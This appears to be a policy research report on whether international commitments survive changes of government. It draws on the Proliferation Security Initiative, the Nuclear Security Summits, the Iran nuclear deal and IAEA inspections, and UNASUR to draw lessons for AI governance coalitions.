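A president who persuades two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty does not prevent the next president from abandoning it. An agreement that Congress approved by statute may be harder to abandon than a treaty. Hathaway and another legal scholar, John Yoo, both think so, although they disagree about much else.

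If the law does not hold a new government to its predecessor's treaties, any extra durability treaties have must come mostly from politics. A treaty that won 67 votes in the Senate usually had support in both parties, so a president from the other party has less reason to leave it. That support can fade, and then little protects the other countries in the treaty beyond a notice period and the risk that leaving would hurt the country's reputation. A declaration with firm support in both parties might therefore outlast a treaty that has lost it.

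Congress can make it harder for a president to leave a treaty. In 2023 it passed a law, which applies only to NATO, forbidding a president to withdraw without either the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

### Commitments after a change of leader

Military coalitions are a useful parallel to informal groups because a government can leave one by ordering its troops home, with no ratification to undo. Pilster and colleagues studied 143 troop contributions by 62 countries to 43 coalition operations between 1946 and 2001. Each operation had more than 1,000 soldiers and a mission of combat or intimidation. In 33 of these contributions, the contributing country changed its leader during the operation. In 19, the country defected, usually by withdrawing its troops before the country leading the coalition ended the operation.

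A change of leader raised the likelihood of early withdrawal by a reported average of 10.21%. This must mean percentage points, because in the same models the odds of withdrawal rose by a factor of 2.5 to 4.8. Only 13% of all contributions ended early, so ten points is a large increase.

However, the estimate rests on few withdrawals, and it counts successors from the same party as changes of leader. Only two democracies changed their governing party or coalition and then withdrew: Ireland from Cyprus after 1973, and Italy from Lebanon after 1983. In the most detailed model, a new leader had a smaller effect in democracies, though this result was too uncertain to rely on, and elections were associated with more withdrawals. An earlier study by Tago of the coalition in Iraq between 2003 and 2006 also found more withdrawals in election months, but no effect of a new leader as such. Some governments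 may therefore withdraw before an election to help them win it.

Pilster and colleagues also left out the countries that led each coalition, reasoning that a leading country has more reason to finish the job. Their result therefore applies only to ordinary members. A change of government threatens an AI coalition most when it happens in a sponsor, and these data cannot show whether sponsors are less likely to leave or just do more damage when they do.

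Research on alliances has produced conflicting results. According to Pilster and colleagues, Gartzke and Gleditsch found that regular turnover made democracies less reliable allies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel examined bilateral alliances between 1919 and 1989 and found no such effect in democracies. In other states, they found that a new ruling coalition made the government more likely to break the alliance.

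Smaller shifts in policy appear in how countries vote at the United Nations. Mehrl cites work by Mattes, Leeds and Carroll showing that these votes change after a new leader takes office, especially one with a different base of support. He also reports that new leaders tend to change their countries' trading partners and are more likely both to start disputes at the World Trade Organization and to settle existing ones. Many of these effects are strongest in autocracies, where fewer institutions can restrain the leader. Each change of leader may therefore matter less in democracies, although they change leaders more often.

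Mehrl expected to find the same pattern in arms sales but did not. He used data from 1950 to 2022 on pairs of countries in which one had recently ordered major weapons from the other, and tested whether a new leader in the buying country made another order less likely. About half of the leadership changes also brought in a new base of support. Across his main models, a change of leader had no clear effect. A change in the base of support lowered the chance of an order by 1.5 percentage points in the most complete model, a drop Mehrl considers negligible. The results were much the same for autocracies and for each buyer's largest suppliers.

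Mehrl suggests, but does not test, that suppliers keep selling because they want influence over the new leader. If so, partners may respond to uncertainty by investing to keep the new leader on their side rather than by investing less, at least when they have something the leader wants. A government with advanced AI expertise might likewise keep sharing it with a partner that has just changed leaders. But Mehrl studied new leaders in the buying countries, so his result does not show how dependable a supplier is after its own election.

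### Why governments leave organizations

Formally leaving an international organization is a more drastic break than voting differently at the United Nations, and changes of leader seem to explain it less well. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) identifies von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2019) as the first systematic study of such exits. The 2019 study covers 188 withdrawals from 493 organizations between 1945 and 2014, fewer than three a year. The main cause was geopolitics rather than nationalism in the departing country. Governments tended to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, or when others had already left.

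This finding weakens the idea that most exits from treaty bodies result from elections, but it conflicts less with the research on leaders than it seems to. The dataset records the year in which a government announced its exit, so it misses governments that remain members but stop paying contributions or leave their seats empty. A change of government can also move a country's preferences away from those of the other members. Researchers often infer those preferences from votes at the United Nations, which new leaders tend to change. Some exits that seem to result from geopolitics may therefore have begun with an election.

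Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild used the same data to test whether an organization's authority over its members makes them more likely to leave. Members give an organization authority when they accept majority votes, and so can be outvoted, or when they let independent staff monitor them or settle disputes. They found that governments were more likely to leave organizations with either kind of authority, and that the effect was stronger for democracies. They argue that elected leaders have more to fear from voters who dislike a decision the government could not block.

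The United States left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 1995 after American business groups complained. It had joined expecting to shape the agenda as a major donor, but most members and the organization's staff resisted its demands.

An AI body that could inspect companies or overrule a government would therefore give a new leader more reason to leave than a forum that only issues communiqués. If the departing country were home to frontier AI companies, the body could survive but lose oversight of many of the most capable systems.

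## The Proliferation Security Initiative and the Nuclear Security Summits

The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, under President George W. Bush, to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that deliver them and the materials for making them. The initiative gives nobody the authority to inspect companies or overrule governments. In 2010 President Obama began the Nuclear Security Summits, at which leaders discussed how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Both were informal coalitions sponsored by the United States, with related aims. The initiative has continued under every president since Bush, but the summits ended after their fourth meeting, in 2016.

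### How the initiative runs without a secretariat

A government joins the initiative by endorsing its Statement of Interdiction Principles. Interdiction means stopping a shipment in transit, for example by boarding a ship or holding a container in port. *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026), from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes endorsement as a political commitment to disrupt such shipments, alone or with other members, in line with domestic and international law. Endorsement gives a navy no new right to board foreign ships. Vabulas and Snidal quote a 2006 explanation of the initiative's appeal, which is that no larger body makes judgments for its supporters and each government decides case by case whether to join an exercise.

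An Operational Experts Group of officials from different fields does much of the continuing work. It often meets just before or after an exercise. In 2010 its Asia-Pacific members met in Cairns just before an Australian exercise, and Arab News Japan (2025) reported plans for a meeting in Tokyo on 5 December 2025, the day after a Japanese exercise.

Six governments take turns hosting the initiative's main exercise in the Asia-Pacific region, under a rotation that members set up in 2013. The United States, New Zealand, Singapore, Australia, Japan and South Korea have each hosted twice since 2014, and the only year without an exercise was 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The next host announces its turn about a year ahead. New Zealand announced its most recent turn in Tokyo in December 2025, and Singapore will host in 2027. The rotation partly substitutes for a secretariat, because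 one government has always publicly promised to host the next exercise.

The Tokyo exercise combined lectures, live training and a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. According to the *APER Joint Statement* (2025) from Japan's Foreign Ministry, forces from Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States trained at sea, while Japanese customs officers, police, diplomats and coast guards practised in port. In Auckland in November 2026, New Zealand's navy rehearsed stopping a suspect ship in the harbour, with help from the US Coast Guard and Australian forces. Maritime NZ, the country's port security regulator, used the event to test its own plans with the port and the customs service, according to its *Keeping our ports secure* (2026). Agencies that get useful training from an exercise have a reason to return, even if their ministers pay little attention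 to the initiative.

### The initiative under later presidents

Although the Proliferation Security Initiative was closely associated with Bush, Obama proposed turning it into a durable international institution in a speech in Prague in April 2009. It never gained a treaty or a secretariat, but it remained active. EDAM, a Turkish think tank, lists several exercises and expert meetings in 2010 alone, including a naval exercise in the Mediterranean led by the US military's European Command. In 2014 members presented a set of tools to help governments build the skills that interdiction requires.

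The rotation continued through Donald Trump's first term, with exercises in Australia, Japan and South Korea. Under Joe Biden, the United States hosted in 2022, and members held a political meeting on the South Korean island of Jeju for the initiative's twentieth anniversary in 2023. There they discussed newer methods of smuggling, such as paying in cryptocurrency or sending technical knowledge electronically instead of shipping equipment.

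The initiative stayed active after Trump returned to office in January 2025. That April, the United States and Slovenia hosted 62 people in Ljubljana (David-Justus and Ellis, 2025, *INSS Participates in Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) Balkans Regional Engagement in Slovenia*). A similar event in Helsinki in June drew 71. France also hosted an exercise in 2025, and in June 2026 the United States again co-hosted a meeting, this time in Oslo, with more than sixty people from 13 countries. The State Department defended these events in the administration's terms, as a way to make America safer and share the burden with allies.

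Attendance at the main exercise has also held up. The Tokyo exercise drew experts from 26 countries. The Auckland exercise drew 150 experts from 30 countries, according to a Korean-language report by VOA (2026).

The initiative has survived four changes of the party in power in the United States, its main sponsor. None of these presidents opposed it, so this record does not show that it could survive a hostile one. Other governments host most of the Asia-Pacific exercises and could probably continue them without the United States. The regional workshops in Europe might be harder to replace, because the United States has co-hosted many of them.

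### Endorsements and results

The number of states endorsing the Proliferation Security Initiative grew from 11 founders in 2003 to 98 in 2010. Malaysia became the 103rd in April 2014, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. By December 2025 there were 116. So 87 states joined in the first seven years and only 18 in the next fifteen.

These figures are a poor measure of how active each member is, since endorsement does not expire. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) still included Afghanistan three years after the Taliban took power there. China was not on the list, which limits what the initiative can do in East Asia even if its members cooperate well.

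Much less is public about whether the initiative stops weapons from reaching their buyers. Vabulas and Snidal credit it with significant seizures, and the participants in the Tokyo exercise called it effective, but neither gave any figures. Even a list of seizures would be hard to interpret, because members act under their own laws and might have stopped the same ships without the initiative. Governments also have good reason to hide how they learned about a shipment. The Tokyo participants hoped that exercises would deter smugglers as well, but nobody can count the shipments that were never sent as a result.

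The initiative is clearly still active, but it is much less certain whether it does what its members founded it to do. The exercises show that governments still prepare to stop shipments together, but not how often they succeed.

### What the summits produced

Obama proposed the first Nuclear Security Summit in the same Prague speech and hosted it in Washington in 2010. Others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Leaders made voluntary pledges about what their own countries would do. Ukraine, for example, promised at the first summit to give up its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, and had done so by the second. Groups of countries also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets".

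The regular Nuclear Security Summits gave leaders a deadline for their public promises, because each leader could expect to discuss them with the others about two years later. At the 2016 summit, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, participants reviewed progress on earlier commitments before they announced new ones.

The summits also helped to bring a binding agreement into force. In 2005, governments agreed to amend the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material to cover material used, stored and transported domestically, as well as material crossing borders. The amendment needed 102 ratifications. NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* attributes the last of these to efforts by summit countries, which had made the amendment a central goal. These governments might eventually have ratified it without the summits, but eleven years had passed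 since they agreed on the text. The amendment's obligations still apply, although the summits have ended.

Some of the voluntary pledges continued outside the summits. In 2014, 35 countries signed a joint statement on strengthening nuclear security and submitted it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which issued it as an information circular, INFCIRC/869. The circular let other countries join without another summit, though it did not make the pledge a treaty obligation. China, India and Jordan had joined by the 2016 summit.

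### Why the summits ended and who took over

Fifty-two countries and four international organizations took part in the last summit, in Washington. Russia had attended the summit in The Hague but refused to attend this one. It said the process lacked democratic accountability and complained about small groups of states that had the hosts' support.

The leaders announced in the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016) that the meeting marked the end of the process "in this format". They affirmed that the earlier communiqués and the 2010 work plan would continue to guide them. They may have stopped then because Obama had less than ten months left in office, Russia had withdrawn its support, and the amendment was about to take effect. Permanent organizations could also do the more technical work without asking dozens of leaders to travel.

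The leaders adopted action plans to support five existing bodies. Three were permanent organizations (Interpol, the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency), and two were informal groups (the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction and the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism). Part of the work therefore passed from one informal coalition to others. The plans were voluntary. They recorded what the summit countries would do as members of these bodies and could not oblige the other members to provide money or staff. Global Risk Insights' commentary *The result of the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit* criticizes the plans as often vague and says that the summit failed to secure universal, concrete commitments on its main goal.

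A separate group of 29 countries agreed to keep meeting through a Nuclear Security Contact Group. According to the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2016), each would appoint a senior official to the group, which would meet every year alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency's General Conference. Its tasks included assessing whether governments had kept their summit promises. It could also advise leaders on whether to hold another summit.

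This design was sensible because the officials already had a reason to be in Vienna for the conference, so no host had to organize a separate event. But the group started with only 29 of the 52 countries, and nothing required the others to answer its questions. Officials also have less influence over a country that has broken a promise than a president who can raise the matter with its leader in person.

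### Explaining the different outcomes

Neglect is the easiest explanation to rule out for the end of the summits, because the participants announced it and arranged for others to take over. A planned end arguably should not count as the death of an informal coalition. Vabulas and Snidal exclude conference series with a specific purpose and a limited duration from their dataset. The follow-up was more exposed to neglect, since no leader had to report on the action plans at another summit.

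The effect of the summits' close association with Obama is harder to assess. He was still in office when they stopped, so a change of president did not end them, but he may have chosen a planned end because he doubted that his successor would host another. Neither Trump in his first term nor Biden revived the series. This is weak evidence that they disliked it, since restarting a summit process takes far more effort than letting an existing exercise go ahead. The initiative's record is more informative, because it shows that an informal coalition can outlast the president who founded it, even when the next president comes from the other party.

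Another possibility is that routine work by officials lasts longer than meetings of leaders. Naval officers and customs inspectors can train together whoever is president, while a leader has to set aside several days for a summit and may not want to spend them on a predecessor's project. The contrast between the two coalitions fits this explanation but does not establish it. G7 leaders have been meeting since 1975, so a series of summits can last for decades. The coalitions' tasks also differed, since smugglers will keep trying to move weapons materials, whereas some of the summits' goals, such as bringing the amendment into force, could be completed.

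The contact group would be a better test, because it took over the summits' subject with officials instead of leaders. If it has met every year and still checks old pledges, that would support the case for routine work. If it has become inactive, the subject or the loss of leaders' attention would more likely explain the difference than the seniority of the people who met.

Needing few resources probably helped the initiative as well. The New Zealand Defence Force's list of its exercises, *OIA 2026 5790 Exercise information* (2026), shows that it had three participants in the 2021 exercise in Singapore, all online. Live exercises with ships and aircraft cost much more, but armed forces need to train anyway. The scarcest resource at a summit is the leaders' time. Resource demands and seniority therefore rise together in these two cases, so comparing them cannot show which matters more.

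The comparison also does not favor officials in every case. Customs officers could not have ratified the amendment, and many governments might have delayed it for years without an upcoming leaders' meeting. For AI, this suggests using summits and similar meetings for decisions that only leaders can make, while agencies exchange test results on a separate schedule, so that the exchange could continue if the summits stopped.

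## The Iran nuclear deal and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was informal, like the Proliferation Security Initiative. None of the presidents who inherited the Initiative wanted to end it, but Donald Trump campaigned against the Iran deal before he took office. The deal operated alongside a treaty body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had a legal right to work in Iran long before 2015. When the US government changed, both an informal commitment and a binding agreement therefore covered Iran's uranium.

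### What the deal limited

Iran reached the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others agreed to lift sanctions.

The deal's main limits were on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 809 of the other atoms to reach 3.67%, which is suitable for power stations. It has to remove about 988 to reach 60%, and about 992 to reach 90%, which is roughly weapons grade. A country that holds uranium enriched to 60% is therefore very close to having material for a bomb.

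Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, and to keep no more than 300 kg of it as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. For ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, compared with about 19,000 installed before the deal. It would not enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for 15 years. US officials estimated that Iran had been two or three months away from enough material for one bomb, and that the limits lengthened that time to at least a year.

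### A political commitment with a UN resolution behind it

In November 2015 the State Department told Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, that the deal consisted of political commitments, that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. John Kerry, the secretary of state who negotiated it, had told Congress in July that it was not a treaty because it had become impossible to get one through the Senate.

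The vote count supports his view, at least for this deal. That May, Congress had passed a law that let it review the deal and vote to reject it. In September, 58 senators, including every Republican, tried to bring a resolution of disapproval to a vote, but 42 Democrats and allied independents blocked them. A treaty would have needed 67 votes, so the deal would have fallen 25 short even if all 42 had voted for it as a treaty.

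Six days after the governments reached the deal, the UN Security Council endorsed it unanimously in Resolution 2231. The resolution asked the IAEA to check that Iran kept its commitments. It also lifted earlier UN sanctions but included an unusual procedure for restoring them, known as snapback. Any government in the deal could report a serious violation to the Council, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could normally veto sanctions on Iran, but they could not veto the return of these sanctions because it did not require a vote. The procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

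Snapback protected the other governments against cheating by Iran. Iran had no comparable protection if the United States restored its own sanctions, except that it could stop keeping its side of the deal.

### The American exit and Iran's response

The deal depended on the US president regularly signing waivers to keep sanctions suspended, because Congress had never repealed the main sanctions laws. In October 2017 Trump declined to certify to Congress that the sanctions relief was justified. This gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions by a fast procedure, but the Republican majority let the deadline pass. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, and all the US sanctions were back by November. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits.

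The other governments stayed in the deal but could not replace what the United States had supplied. Banks and oil buyers in other countries stopped dealing with Iran because they feared losing access to the American market. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to handle trade with Iran without using dollars, but it completed only one transaction before it closed in 2023.

Iran kept to the limits for another year, then broke them in steps. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg limit and began enriching to about 4.5%. It resumed enrichment at Fordow that November, and in January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuges. Conservatives won the parliamentary election that February, and in December, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and less cooperation with inspectors. Iran reached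 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April.

Joe Biden wanted to restore the deal, and indirect talks began in Vienna in April 2021. They stopped in June, when Iran elected a conservative president, and resumed in late November. During the break, Western governments dropped a planned rebuke of Iran at the IAEA after Tehran agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. They may have gone easier on Iran at the treaty body partly to save the informal deal.

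Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw the United States from the deal again. Biden could not give one, because the deal was only a political commitment. The negotiators came close to a final text in 2022 but failed to agree on the guarantee, the US listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organization, and an IAEA investigation into undeclared nuclear sites. The second Trump administration opened new talks in April 2025, and Israel attacked Iran two days before the sixth round.

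The Trump administration tried to restore UN sanctions through the deal's "snapback" procedure in August 2020, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected, mostly because the United States had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed, used snapback in August 2025, less than two months before it expired, and the sanctions returned that September. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) links their return to the failure of the United States and Iran to agree on restoring the deal. Iran, Russia and China reject the restored resolutions as invalid.

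### The legal basis of the inspections

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that countries did not divert it to weapons. Its inspectors' right to visit a country's nuclear sites comes from a separate safeguards agreement with that country, not from the country's membership in the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires such an agreement from every party without nuclear weapons. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN watchdog calls on Iran* notes, and its safeguards agreement entered into force in May 1974. Both remained binding on the Islamic Republic after the 1979 revolution overthrew the monarchy that had accepted them.

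Under the agreement, Iran must account for its nuclear material and let inspectors check the accounts. This works best at sites that a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they checked its declared facilities. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model for further agreements that give inspectors more information and access to more places. Another rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a country to send the agency design information for a nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one.

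Iran signed an Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections, in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, and again from January 2016 as part of the nuclear deal. Unlike ordinary inspections, the wider inspections therefore depended largely on the deal.

North Korea had already shown how little the agency could do against a government that refused inspections altogether. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few weeks later and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

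### What inspectors could still see after 2018

The American exit did not immediately affect the inspections. In 2020, according to Crisis Group, inspectors used the Additional Protocol to take environmental samples at one of two suspect sites in Iran, and they planned to visit the other later the same month. By then, Iran had broken several of the deal's limits.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and Code 3.1. Iran had never ratified the protocol, but the agency considers Code 3.1 a legal obligation that Iran cannot drop on its own. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer say how many centrifuges Iran has.

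Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, measure the uranium there and tell other governments almost exactly how much Iran had, although they could not stop Iran from building up its stock. By 13 June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, almost 49 times what the deal allowed when both are measured by uranium content. This included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The 60% uranium would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

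### How the agency lost access in 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the strikes began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

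Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation. Mehr News' *الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي* reports that 221 of the 223 members present voted for it. Under the law, cooperation could resume only if Iran's nuclear sites and scientists were secure and its right to enrich uranium was respected. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

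Inspectors regained some access that autumn. Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to IAEA (2025). They did not enter the bombed ones. On 20 November the board demanded information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the agency once more stopped inspecting.

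Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the agency cannot verify the status of those outside Bushehr or say where the uranium enriched to 60% is. One of the declared facilities is an enrichment plant at Isfahan whose exact location the agency does not know. Under Code 3.1, Iran should have sent design information when it decided to build the plant. Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching uranium because its plants were damaged, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but inspectors cannot confirm this.

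### Why a binding agreement did not guarantee access

The IAEA cannot force its way into a site, so it depends on the host government for entry. If the host refuses, the IAEA's board can find a violation and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An AI agency on the same model would also depend on host governments for entry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) mentions such an agency among current proposals.

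The process was slow. Under the agency's statute, the board "shall report" non-compliance, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three times the board put this off. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), a statement for the United States, Britain, France and Germany, defends the delay as a way to give Iran more chances to cooperate. The board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, almost 15 months after finding the violation. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

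The previous referral, in 2006, led to several rounds of sanctions because Russia and China accepted them. The law was the same in 2026, but the great powers no longer agreed. The Council also had less left to threaten, since the old sanctions were already back in force.

Iran argues that it cannot allow normal inspections while it is under attack. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat. Russia and China support this position. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* describes a joint statement in which the three governments said that full inspections would require an end to the attacks and credible guarantees against new ones.

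The argument has some merit, since the agency withdrew its own inspectors for safety and the United States is demanding access to sites that it bombed. But according to Farrey's statement, the agency sees no current technical or safety reason to stay away, and danger to inspectors does not explain why Iran has withheld written reports about its uranium. Iran may fear that reporting the uranium's location would help an attacker find it. It may also want to keep its remaining uranium to bargain with.

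By 19 November 2026, inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". The agency instead suggested that inspectors return in "incremental steps", as quoted in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Even Iran's legal duty to accept inspections could end, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice and Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) describes growing support for withdrawal among Iranian politicians, although the foreign minister said on 1 November that Iran remained a member and kept its commitments. The head of parliament's national security committee has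 since said that parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership decided to leave (Kommersant, *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*).

### What outlasted the change of government

| Part of the oversight | Legal basis | How long it lasted after May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on enrichment | Political commitment | 14 months, until Iran exceeded them |
| Wider inspections | Additional Protocol, signed but not ratified | 33 months, until Iran stopped applying it |
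| Ordinary inspections of enrichment plants | Ratified treaty and safeguards agreement | Seven years, until the attacks of June 2025 |
| Snapback of UN sanctions | Security Council resolution | Seven years, until European governments used it |

The more binding parts lasted longer, perhaps because Iran started with the steps that carried the least legal risk. Exceeding the limits broke a political commitment that the United States had already abandoned, while expelling the inspectors would have violated a treaty and could have united the Security Council against Iran. But Iran may also have kept the inspectors because a growing stock of 60% uranium puts more pressure on other governments if independent inspectors confirm that it exists.

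The comparison is also not fully direct, because the United States was a party to the deal but not to Iran's safeguards agreement. The US withdrawal from the deal therefore gave Iran no legal grounds to end ordinary inspections. Those inspections continued after a change of government in the United States, the deal's main sponsor, but this does not show that they would have survived a similar change of policy in Iran.

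The deal formally lasted until October 2025. The IAEA's *September 2025 Board Report* (2025) still covered Iran's commitments under the deal a few weeks before it ended, more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits.

### Would a ratified treaty have held?

In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" any agreement that Congress had not approved. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that a new administration could not simply discard its predecessor's international commitments. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, as the senators had warned a president could, but this does not show that a treaty would have survived.

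The best argument that the deal would have lasted longer as a treaty is that Trump would have had to reject something that part of his own party had approved. To win 67 votes in the Senate, Barack Obama would have needed at least 21 Republicans, even with the support of every Democrat and allied independent. Nyarko's finding that US treaties outlast executive agreements also supports this argument, although the nuclear deal was neither. Congress's failure to restore sanctions in 2017 also suggests that some Republicans who had opposed the deal were reluctant to be responsible for ending it.

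Some doubt that a treaty would have lasted, because presidents have left treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, without asking the Senate. Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 93 votes to five, in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. These cases do not prove that a treaty offers no protection, since the United States accused Russia of violating both treaties that Trump left and has stayed in most of its other treaties.

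A closer parallel is the 1955 Treaty of Amity between the United States and Iran, which the Senate had approved. After Trump restored sanctions in 2018, Iran sued the United States under the treaty at the International Court of Justice. On 3 October the court ordered the United States to let through food, medicine and parts needed for the safety of civil aircraft. The same day Pompeo, now secretary of state, announced that the United States was ending the treaty. The treaty required a year's notice, but the sanctions on Iranian oil and banking went ahead in November.

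A ratified nuclear treaty would probably have delayed the American exit and made it more politically damaging, and it might have given Iran a court in which to challenge the sanctions. It is much less likely to have kept a determined president in the deal. A treaty was never a realistic option on the terms Obama negotiated. Winning over more Republicans would probably have required stricter limits on Iran, which Iran might have refused. The alternative to the political commitment in 2015 may have been no deal, in which case Iran would not have accepted the limits it kept for more than three years.

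## UNASUR and the Lima Group after elections in South America

The Union of South American Nations (UNASUR) had a ratified treaty, which the Iran deal lacked, as well as a secretariat and a budget. It still stopped working in 2018, seven years after the treaty entered into force. Several of its members also belonged to the Lima Group, an informal coalition that foreign ministers formed in 2017 to press for democracy in Venezuela. New presidents took their countries out of both groups. UNASUR is therefore the strongest counterexample to the belief that a treaty and a secretariat protect cooperation from the effects of elections.

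### What the treaty created

All twelve South American governments signed UNASUR's treaty in Brasília on 23 May 2008. It needed nine ratifications to enter into force. The United Nations' *South American Union of Nations Constitutive Treaty* (2008) dates the ninth, from Uruguay, to 9 February 2011, and the treaty entered into force thirty days later. The legislatures of Brazil, Colombia and Paraguay had also approved it by the end of 2011.

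Under the treaty, presidents would meet every year and foreign ministers every six months, and members would take turns holding UNASUR's presidency. A secretary-general in Quito, Ecuador, would lead a permanent staff who did not take instructions from any government. Members also set up twelve councils of ministers, on subjects such as defence and infrastructure, and a health institute in Rio de Janeiro.

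Every UNASUR decision, including the choice of secretary-general, needed consensus, so a single government could block it. Even an approved decision took effect in a member country only after that country wrote it into its own law, and under UNASUR's English text of the treaty, any member could exempt itself from a policy indefinitely. A member could leave with six months' notice.

### How UNASUR lost its members

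Ernesto Samper, a former president of Colombia, was due to step down as UNASUR's secretary-general in June 2016. The members had not chosen a successor, so they extended his term to January 2017 and then left the post empty. Argentina proposed one of its diplomats, José Octavio Bordón, but Venezuela and Bolivia opposed him, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *A Requiem for UNASUR*.

In April 2018 Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Peru suspended their participation in UNASUR and stopped paying into its budget. They wanted Bolivia, which was taking over the rotating presidency, to call a meeting to fill the vacant post of secretary general. CEPR's *Toward a New UNASUR* (2022), a study from a Washington think tank, points out that the treaty does not allow members to suspend their participation, but nobody could make the six pay. Brazil's share of the budget was 39% and Argentina's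 16.5%, according to Primicias' *Después de seis años, la Unasur podría volver a la escena internacional*.

The decision to suspend payments seems to have surprised UNASUR's day-to-day officials. In *Crisis in South American regionalism and Brazilian protagonism in Unasur*, Barros and Gonçalves (2021) examined Brazilian diplomatic cables from the time and found that national delegations had been negotiating the next budget without discussing whether members might stop paying. In April, the delegations estimated that the existing money would last only until July. The paper concludes that the presidents alone decided to suspend payments. That July, a commentary from Inter-American Dialogue (2018) said that UNASUR had in practice ceased to exist.

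Iván Duque promised during Colombia's 2018 election campaign to leave UNASUR, and he gave formal notice of withdrawal in August, the month he took office. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Paraguay followed in 2019, and Uruguay in March 2020. Ecuador's president, Lenín Moreno, also asked UNASUR to return its headquarters building.

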